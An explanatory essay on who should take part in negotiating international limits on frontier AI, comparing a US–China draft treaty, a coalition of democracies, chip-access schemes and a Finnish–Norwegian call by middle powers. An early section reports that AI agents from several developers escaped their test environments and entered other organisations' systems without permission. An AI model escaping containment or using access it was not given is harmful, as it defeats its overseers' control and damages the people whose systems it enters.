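# Who has a right to take part in negotiating limits on frontier AI

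## What is being negotiated, and what standing means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can write software, draft a contract and carry out a long task on the internet, whereas older kinds of AI did one job each, such as reading number plates. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier systems. But people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*, and an accident or attack involving a frontier system could affect countries other than the one where its developer is based.

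Governments, companies and scholars disagree about who should take part in negotiating limits on frontier AI, meaning agreed restrictions on building or releasing it. Standing is a recognised claim to take part in the negotiation. Much of the argument concerns three partly overlapping groups of states. Developer states host the companies that build frontier AI. Affected states are those with people or interests that frontier AI or limits on it may seriously harm or benefit, though where to draw that line is disputed. Middle powers, such as Canada, host no frontier developer but have a market, resources or diplomatic weight that developers must take into account.

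### The limits under discussion

Within a few months in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta escaped their testing environments and got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, which gave the subject some urgency. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, attributes these incidents to badly designed test environments. Proposed remedies range from a ceiling on computing power to a complete halt.

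Computing power, or compute, is the processing that specialised chips do when a company trains or runs an AI system. A compute cap would limit the amount used to train one system, or the number of chips a company or country may hold. Inspectors can count chips, which makes a cap easier to check than a promise about software. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a system can do, and a strict cap may become loose within a year because developers keep getting more ability out of less compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than Grok 4 and comparable results on several benchmarks.

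Mandatory tests would require developers to let evaluators check a system for dangerous abilities before its release. Finland and Norway asked for such tests in an appeal they launched in September 2026. Some proposals tie the duty to a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers agreed duties or talks. One such proposal, in the Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, would add inspections for only the most capable systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear sites. Tests before release would not cover systems that a company keeps for its own use.

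Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants slower AI development, which he calls "pacing the frontier," and said in September that his company would slow down. But The Indian Express explains that a firm that holds back alone gives its competitors an advantage, and a country that does so fears that its rivals will gain one.

A halt is the most far-reaching limit. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That bill is national, and an international halt would need a similar commitment from every state able to build such a system.

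The word "superintelligence" now has two meanings. Researchers use it for a hypothetical system that outdoes people in virtually every field. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, gives the new term the meaning US law already gives "artificial intelligence", so it covers quite ordinary software. Some agencies were still saying "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The White House also said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A treaty would have to specify which meaning it uses, because an American document about "super intelligence"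 may concern any AI, while a proposal to ban superintelligence concerns something much narrower that may not exist yet.

### Who holds the computing power

By one common set of figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The Paris Peace Forum published these figures in November 2025 in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The US and Chinese figures match the results of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study that added up the performance of 500 large AI computing clusters by country. Those two figures reflect the clusters as they stood in spring 2025.

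A newer estimate tracks where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research organisation's collection of data and reports, includes an October 2026 analysis of customs records and domestic production. It finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. This does not show a decline from 75 per cent, because the earlier figure covers large clusters at a single date and the newer one covers several years of deliveries. The American share is probably rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

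None of these numbers is exact, and China's are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Officials also use different figures. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American share of global computing power at only 50 per cent in 2025 and predicted that it would reach 80 per cent by 2028, with China at 15 per cent (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*).

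Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Among the systems covered in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, industry's share of total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. Even a developer state would therefore be negotiating largely over machines it does not own.

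Other measures rank countries differently. The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which summarises the Stanford report. By that count China looks close to the United States, though it is a distant second in compute. The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, Britain 523 and China 449, but these figures count a small server hall the same as a vast campus. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A rule that gave states a say in proportion to their part in frontier AI would need to specify how to measure that part.

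### The stages of a negotiation

An agreement between states goes through several stages, and a state can take part in one but not the next. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and civil society groups now take part in much of AI diplomacy, but that states still make the decisions in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out agreements. Only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant of these efforts. His evidence runs to mid-2025 and mostly concerns soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

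Setting the agenda comes first and can settle a good deal before drafting begins. The Group of 20 (G20), made up of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, shows how much a chair can do. The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, has cut the forum's sixteen working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The United States has also left the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who traditionally attend, off the guest list for the December summit, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that cites Reuters.

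Drafting settles the wording of the text, such as what counts as a frontier system, where a threshold lies and who may inspect. A few chosen states may draft among themselves, which is small-group negotiation (called minilateralism in the academic literature), or drafting may take place in a universal forum, which is open to all states on equal terms, such as the UN General Assembly. Adoption is when the negotiators accept a text as final. It does not bind any state to a treaty, because each state must still consent, usually by ratifying. A state that never joins is a non-party.

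A state that did not help negotiate the treaty may join later, by accession. It then accepts the existing terms, and its first real chance to change them comes when the parties amend the treaty. Amendment could matter more for AI than for most subjects, because a compute ceiling or a capability threshold may be outdated within months. If the founders keep the power to amend for themselves, a state that joins later agrees to follow future rules it will have no say in.

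Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, such as by counting chips, inspecting data centres or testing models. Enforcement is how they respond to a breach, for instance by cutting off the supply of chips. A place can matter at these stages because of what it makes or hosts, whether or not it helped write the rules. For example, a compute cap would probably need some record of the chips that leave the plants of TSMC, a Taiwanese company, but Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations.

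### Voice, vote and veto

Standing also varies in strength. A party with only a voice may speak, but the others may ignore it. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. Neither could vote, because only the Council's fifteen member states can. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI in the same chamber, speaking for the United States, which has both a vote and a veto.

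A participant with a vote helps make the decision but can be outvoted. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. In 2018, after a group of government experts on state conduct in cyberspace had deadlocked, the Assembly created two rival successors. Russia sponsored a working group open to every member, and the United States backed a smaller expert group. Neither country could block the other's group, because creating one required only a majority.

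A veto allows a single party to block what the rest want. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. (These talks do not cover frontier AI development.) They met under a convention that requires all its members to agree. Nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, while the United States, Israel, Russia and other arms producers objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The meeting ended by extending the talks for two more years. A proposal by seven countries to open negotiations on a rule book also failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

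A rule of that kind gives the smallest member the same veto as the largest. Some states have something close to a veto even without such a rule. China could defeat many limits on frontier AI just by staying out, because its developers would keep developing models and other countries could use them.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

In early December 2026 no governments are formally negotiating binding limits on frontier development. Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), though they agreed on a channel for AI safety. At the UN that same week, Trump rejected the international cooperation that Amodei and Altman had called for. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best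 option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That statement concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what companies can build. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal has no legal force, and governments would still have to negotiate the details (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

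The subject does come up regularly in several places:

- the United Nations, through the General Assembly, the Security Council, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a Scientific Panel;
- the channel between the United States and China;
- the G20, where the American presidency treats AI mainly as a source of growth;
- international AI summits, which individual governments host;
- the OECD, UNESCO and the Japanese-led Hiroshima AI Process, which produce principles and codes of conduct.

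The next large meeting is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) lists two meetings after that, the second UN Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and a Swiss AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Japan also wants to host a summit but has not named a date.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and plans to hold its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has told the UN that AI will be central to the presidency and that he wants a single set of global principles and standards. It is not yet clear how firm a priority this is. An official who described possible British priorities to Reuters listed public debt, reform of the international financial system, private investment and the development banks, but not AI.

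## The view that the leading AI states should settle the limits first

A limit on frontier AI can work only if the countries able to exceed it accept it. Several proposals conclude from this that the leading AI states should negotiate first, and that other countries should join later on terms those states have written. Supporters of these proposals think a country's right to take part should depend on its AI capability, but they disagree about China. Some name the United States and China as the founders. Others begin with the United States and its democratic allies and leave out China, the second most capable country, at least at first.

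The argument is mostly practical. The United States and China together have between 80 and 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, depending on the estimate. The most capable systems would keep improving if every government except these two agreed to a cap on training. An agreement between the two alone would slow most frontier development at once, and the remaining task would be to stop others from catching up. Each additional government that must consent can also delay or reject the agreement. A country without any frontier developer may well be safer under a limit that two other countries wrote than under no limit.

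This makes the leading states' consent indispensable, but it doesn't give them a moral claim to decide for everyone. How much their position justifies depends on how they use it. One group of researchers has written a full draft treaty along these lines, so readers can check what everyone else would get.

### A treaty with two countries in charge

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

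Supporters of this view think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries would last longer, but another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. They conclude that the United States and China must agree on limits first, and that nearly every other country must then join.

All the parties would form a coalition, but power would lie with an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspect sites, and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system day to day. Council decisions would require consensus, so each member could veto them, and each could also veto the technical body's actions. Only council members would pay for the regular budget.

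The other parties would have much less say. The council could invite some of them to join its discussions and could show them sensitive information, but they would not have a vote. Any party could recommend an amendment, but the council could ignore it. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it, without ratification by anyone else. A review conference open to all parties would meet every three years but could not change the text.

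A country that joined could therefore have its obligations changed without its consent. It could leave only with twelve months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for concentrating power in this way: no agreement is viable without these two governments, and an agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties must approve a change. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at an unchanged ceiling would achieve what once took nine times as much computation. The draft also restricts research to slow this trend, but some progress would probably continue. A treaty that needed dozens of parliaments to ratify each adjustment would fall behind that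 progress.

For that reason the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it.

The case for speed is good for technical thresholds. It is weaker for the treaty's purposes and the council's membership, which the same two governments could also amend by themselves, because nobody needs to change those within a month. Scher and colleagues leave room for a larger council, and expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development may win seats by bargaining. But a country with neither would have little to bargain with, however much harm AI could do there.

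A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus. Nothing in the article stops the country under suspicion from voting, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the technical body learns. A third country that suspected either of them would have no such access and would depend on its own intelligence services.

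### What the thresholds would mean in practice

The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Developers could train freely below 10^22 operations but would need permission between 10^22 and 10^24. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, as would further training of more than 10^23 operations on a model that existed before the treaty.

The ceiling of 10^24 operations is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many. The lower threshold of 10^22 is also within reach of a fairly small organisation. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second under favourable conditions. They would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the ceiling in about two years. The draft would also require any larger cluster to be in a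 declared, monitored facility.

The other parties' standing is clearest in the middle band. Before a run of this size could begin in any member country, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve it in writing, at the site. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations would need approval from both countries, but Brazil would have no say over a similar run in California. The technical body could exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, but only if neither council member objected.

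Trade in chipmaking equipment would work in a similar way. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Under the draft, it could not sell one to a customer in another member country unless the council agreed by consensus, and the Netherlands would have no seat on the council. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

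A two-member council does not fit well with the principle that a state's right to take part depends on its capability. A post by MIRI's governance team, which defends the same treaty, counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players because they control crucial links in the supply chain. Besides Taiwan's processors, AI chips need memory, which comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. Applied strictly, the principle would give these places a share of the decisions. The council reflects who builds the models and who has the most political weight, but it leaves out most of the places that make the hardware.

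Taiwan is a further difficulty because it could hardly sign a treaty that China led. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would take on the duties of a member without being one, even though it makes most of the chips the treaty covers.

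### Joining, or staying out

The draft has no article on accession. It relies on incentives to bring countries in, which the MIRI post describes at length. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and funding for a share of their costs. The founders would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, limits on raw materials and, if necessary, sanctions.

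Members would also normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines to make them. Even sales of other advanced chips, a broad category that includes those in smartphones, would need the technical body's authorisation. A non-party could still rent computing power inside a member country, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues mention that members could stop this too.

The most serious provision would allow a member to use sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes on data centres if there were credible evidence that any state, including one that had never signed, was developing superintelligence or was about to start. The member would have to try other means first unless time was short, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

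Whether that is defensible depends largely on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues believe that a single mistake anywhere could kill everyone, and on that view a country has no more right to run the experiment than to release a lethal virus. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower will see two powerful countries and their partners claiming a right to bomb computer facilities in states that had no part in writing the rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify their plan. But the governments of those states would want some say in who judges the evidence, and the draft leaves that judgment to the member that acts and, afterwards, to the council.

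Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a larger group. He assumes that China and all the members of NATO sign a compute cap, and asks when they should relax it. This membership is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, meant to test whether an agreement could survive with some capable countries outside, and not a recommendation about who should take part. He thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign. Compared with a council of two, his group adds countries such as the Netherlands, Britain, France and Canada, but it still omits Japan, South Korea and India.

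Finke recommends that the cap last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for lifting it. A signatory could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with the twelve that Scher and colleagues ask for. He chose four months to keep the notice short enough for signatories to stay ahead of a country that had not signed. If such a country obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit, it would still have to build a data centre, and the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months.

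In this scheme, outsiders matter mainly as possible rivals. Finke argues that signatories will press other states to join because the main risks threaten all of humanity. But if lifting the cap too early would endanger everyone, people in Nigeria or Indonesia have as much at stake in that decision as people in Belgium, and it is unclear why only the signatories' assessment should count.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

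The two governments have begun to talk about AI risk, but they have not publicly discussed anything close to these drafts. The talks developed over three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. After the May meeting in Beijing, a contributor to a DigiChina expert forum at Stanford University, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the start of institution-building between the two governments a profound achievement that had attracted little notice. The same contributor noted that the United States had eased some controls on AI chips, while China had suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November.

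The September summit in Washington produced the channel for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to work on crisis communications between their militaries. China's one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw an effort to make the relationship more durable and less dependent on the two leaders personally.

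Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and to use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned against illusions about how much their interests differ.

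In Shenzhen, the United States and China then reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. When Bessent described it in a television interview, he also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, Reuters reported. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

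Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path from the present to their treaty, which gives a rough measure of progress so far. In the first stage, the two heads of state would rule out certain uses of AI, and each side would promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. The second stage would add secure channels between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would lead negotiations on a ban above the compute ceiling only after that. The incident channel and the military understanding resemble steps in the first two stages, but the governments have announced no reports on their systems, no notice of training runs and no talks about a ceiling.

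This record gives some support for starting with two countries. The United States and China set up a channel within months, despite deep mistrust, and needed no other country's permission. A larger group might have spent those months arguing over its agenda.

But it also shows a weakness in the argument. The United States is indispensable because it leads in AI, and that lead gives it a reason to refuse limits. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The state whose consent matters most may be the last to give it, and keeping the talks small doesn't change that. It may even reduce the pressure to agree, because the countries with the least to gain from the race are excluded.

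The talks so far also offer little to third countries. The two governments have described a channel for alerting each other, but nothing they have announced would oblige either of them to warn Kenya if an American or Chinese system caused an accident that spread there.

### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a different founding group, a global coalition of democracies that would build AI according to shared values and gradually draw in the rest of the world.

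He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, perhaps within a year or two. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, ten million of whom could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones and ten million on intelligence. A country three years behind would be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression far more effective and perhaps permanent. He therefore thinks the most powerful countries need to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against repression by AI.

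The coalition's members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, and jointly deny both to adversaries. They would defend each other against AI-enabled attacks, coordinate their responses to job losses and reject the use of AI for repression. They would also align their safety rules. At home, Amodei wants independent testing of every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block the release of a model that failed.

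This arrangement is looser than the MIRI draft. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so no council could change a member's obligations without its agreement, and there would be no common ceiling on training. The limits would be set by similar national laws. Members would act together to control the supply of hardware, and those controls would fall on outsiders.

It also changes what entitles a state to a say. Capability still matters, because the coalition's strength comes from American companies and allied chipmakers, but a state must first pass a political test. China would be outside even though it has far more AI compute than any American ally, while a democracy with no AI industry could be a founding member. Less closely aligned countries could join later if they accepted the coalition's standards in exchange for its benefits, but as under the MIRI draft, they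 would be joining on terms that others had written.

Amodei has a commercial interest in chip controls, since they hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. But in the same essay he also asks for binding tests of Anthropic's own products, and the argument about power does not depend on who makes it. When he spoke to the Security Council in September, he was also calling for international cooperation on AI, so the June essay may not be his final view on who should take part.

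Events soon showed that allies in an American-led coalition could lose access to AI. On 12 June, the day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. The order applied to foreign users in general, allies as well as adversaries. The models became available again on 1 July. But a democracy that relied on the coalition for AI would want a written guarantee of access, and probably some influence over any decision to cut it off.

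### Chips as the price of entry

A test of conduct could replace the political test. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let a state import the most advanced chips only if it regulated frontier AI properly at home. An International AI Agency would certify each state's regulation, much as the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

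Under the scheme, a government would first require its own developers to report very large training runs, secure their models against theft and submit to tests. The agency would then check that the national rules meet a common standard. Only countries that pass would get the chips. To make this enforceable, each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would later check at random that chips were where the registry listed them.

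The proposal relies on the fact that few companies make the hardware. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three producers worldwide, whereas the goods on the international nuclear control lists have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A few governments could therefore enforce an import rule that would be unworkable for most products.

Belfield starts from the threshold that regulators used in 2024, 10^26 operations, which is a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Training runs above that threshold would face closer scrutiny but would not be illegal. Because the scheme requires less of everyone, it may be easier to join, but it would also let frontier AI keep advancing under supervision.

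Belfield's proposal is fairer in one respect than a coalition of democracies when it comes to who may take part. Any state can in principle pass a test of its regulation, whatever its form of government, and can know in advance what it has to do. But someone has to write the test. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the AI summits and a network of government safety institutes. The network's members at the time were the United States and ten of its partners, most of them in Europe or Asia and none in Africa or Latin America. He also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier systems together, with agreements with adversaries as the last of five phases.

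Both chip schemes assume that progress will continue to require huge numbers of advanced chips, a weakness Belfield acknowledges. If developers learned to do much more with fewer chips, or could spread training over many small sites, the threat of losing access would be weaker. China may also be reducing its dependence on foreign chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy with a licence, as they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

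### The objection that the danger does not stop at the border

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Toda Peace Institute published Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but rejects his international proposals. A biological weapon designed with the help of AI, or an AI system out of control, would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

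He argues that any serious system for managing such risks needs verification and legitimacy, which a closed group will struggle to provide. Verification requires access to the places where the danger is, including places whose governments the members do not trust. For the system to be legitimate, countries that have to follow the rules should have had some part in shaping them. He points out that the main nuclear institutions included rivals as well as friends.

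Ryan especially criticises the essay for treating developing countries only as recipients of benefits. Many of them are among the most exposed to harm. Their hospitals have little spare capacity for an epidemic, their infrastructure is poorly defended against cyberattack, and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms. He adds that democracies have a particular reason to care about excluding these countries, because a coalition that claims authority from democratic values undermines that claim when it writes rules for people it has shut out. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying limits on frontier AI, and he would give the most exposed states a central role in setting testing standards.

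A defender of the small coalition can accept what Ryan says about the danger and still deny that everyone must take part from the beginning. Ryan describes how the United States rejected a draft on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of work, and the negotiations collapsed. He concludes that governments should start early on verification. But the episode also suggests that a broad process cannot prevent one powerful state from refusing, and a decade is too long for AI. On this view, the indispensable countries should agree first and widen the group once there is something worth joining. Amodei also hopes that the whole world would eventually belong.

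The MIRI post answers the point about verification more directly. Its author concedes that researchers could move to non-party countries, compancould hide projects in them, and cheap AI services based there could undercut firms that follow the rules, but argues that a country without advanced chips cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time. If the coalition controls the chip supply, it can reduce the danger from non-parties without their cooperation, and the chips they already have will gradually wear out or become obsolete.

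This answer works well for a coalition that includes China. The MIRI post says it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies were all members. The answer works much less well for a coalition of democracies, because China, the most important outsider, already has a large stock of chips and is building an industry to make more. Export controls may slow China down, but they do not let anyone inspect a Chinese data centre. Ryan's objection about verification is therefore strongest against a coalition of democracies, which is the version he was criticising. A core of the United States and China would largely answer it.

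His objection about legitimacy applies to both versions, because neither would let the countries most exposed to harm help write the first set of rules. But the leading states could adopt part of his remedy without giving up much. They could give exposed countries a say in how the system works, through seats on the bodies that design tests and reporting standards, while keeping the decision to start it for themselves.

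## The view that states without frontier developers should act together

Middle powers can settle a position among themselves and use whatever the developers need from them to get it heard. They do not have to wait for the developer states to write terms, or for all 193 UN members to agree on some. On this view, a state earns a part in the negotiation because frontier AI could harm it and because it has something to offer or withhold, even if it could never build such a system.

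The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for AI incidents but not on any limits, and a country outside their talks can do little to hurry them. If every state must agree, a few objectors can hold up the rest, as they did at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A group of willing states can start at once and leave out any state that would block it.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, gave a simpler reason for acting in an interview in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The interview appeared on 16 September, a week after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly warned about the pace of development. Støre was already in touch with other governments, and five days after the interview he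 and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had a text with 22 names on it.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The Finnish president's website carries the full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is barely a page long. Its signatories make three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
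2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and evaluation they can trust.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

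Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the signatories ask UN members only to "explore" it. They specify no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times, and they don't ask for a compute cap, a slowdown or a halt. Their third demand also leaves the decision to the UN's members, and the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative the same day. The signatories are therefore claiming a right to set the agenda, not to make rules for everyone else.

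The 22 signatories are Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other European countries are Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The remaining countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission, while the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries.

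The group is more varied than a coalition of democracies, since it includes two Gulf monarchies, but it is not especially representative. More than half the countries are European, two are African and none is in Latin America or South Asia.

According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call by middle powers. The United States and China, as developer states, were unlikely to be among the first signatories. The other four absences matter more, because these countries are some of the largest economies without a frontier developer of their own. Britain did not sign even though its prime minister said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

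By late October the list of signatories had grown to more than 30 states and the Commission, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate, în urma atacului cibernetic*. Stubb and Støre then held an online meeting, which Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates to 28 October. Leaders and ministers discussed a common framework of principles that every state could accept and developers could apply. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will study possible international mechanisms.

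Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, came to that meeting while her country was under a large cyberattack, which AI had probably made easier. She asked for access to defensive tools and expertise. A small state in that position needs help long before anyone agrees on a treaty, and the Call addresses that need in its second demand.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Hardware gives states without frontier developers their greatest leverage. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments together restricted what their chip industries sell, they could slow the growth of computing power in both the United States and China.

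Markets give more countries some influence. Developers want foreign customers, and a government can require tests before it lets a company sell to them. The European Union already does something similar. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and puts extra duties on the provider, wherever the provider is based.

Energy matters because data centres use so much of it. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from 12 November, mentions clean energy among the two countries' strengths and proposes cooperation on hosting computing power. Talent probably gives these states the least leverage. Canada has Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, but a government can hardly forbid its researchers to take jobs in California.

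These advantages are spread very unevenly. The Netherlands could stop the sale of an essential machine, but Moldova has almost no leverage. A coalition would have to persuade the few members with substantial leverage to use it for the others, at some cost to their own companies.

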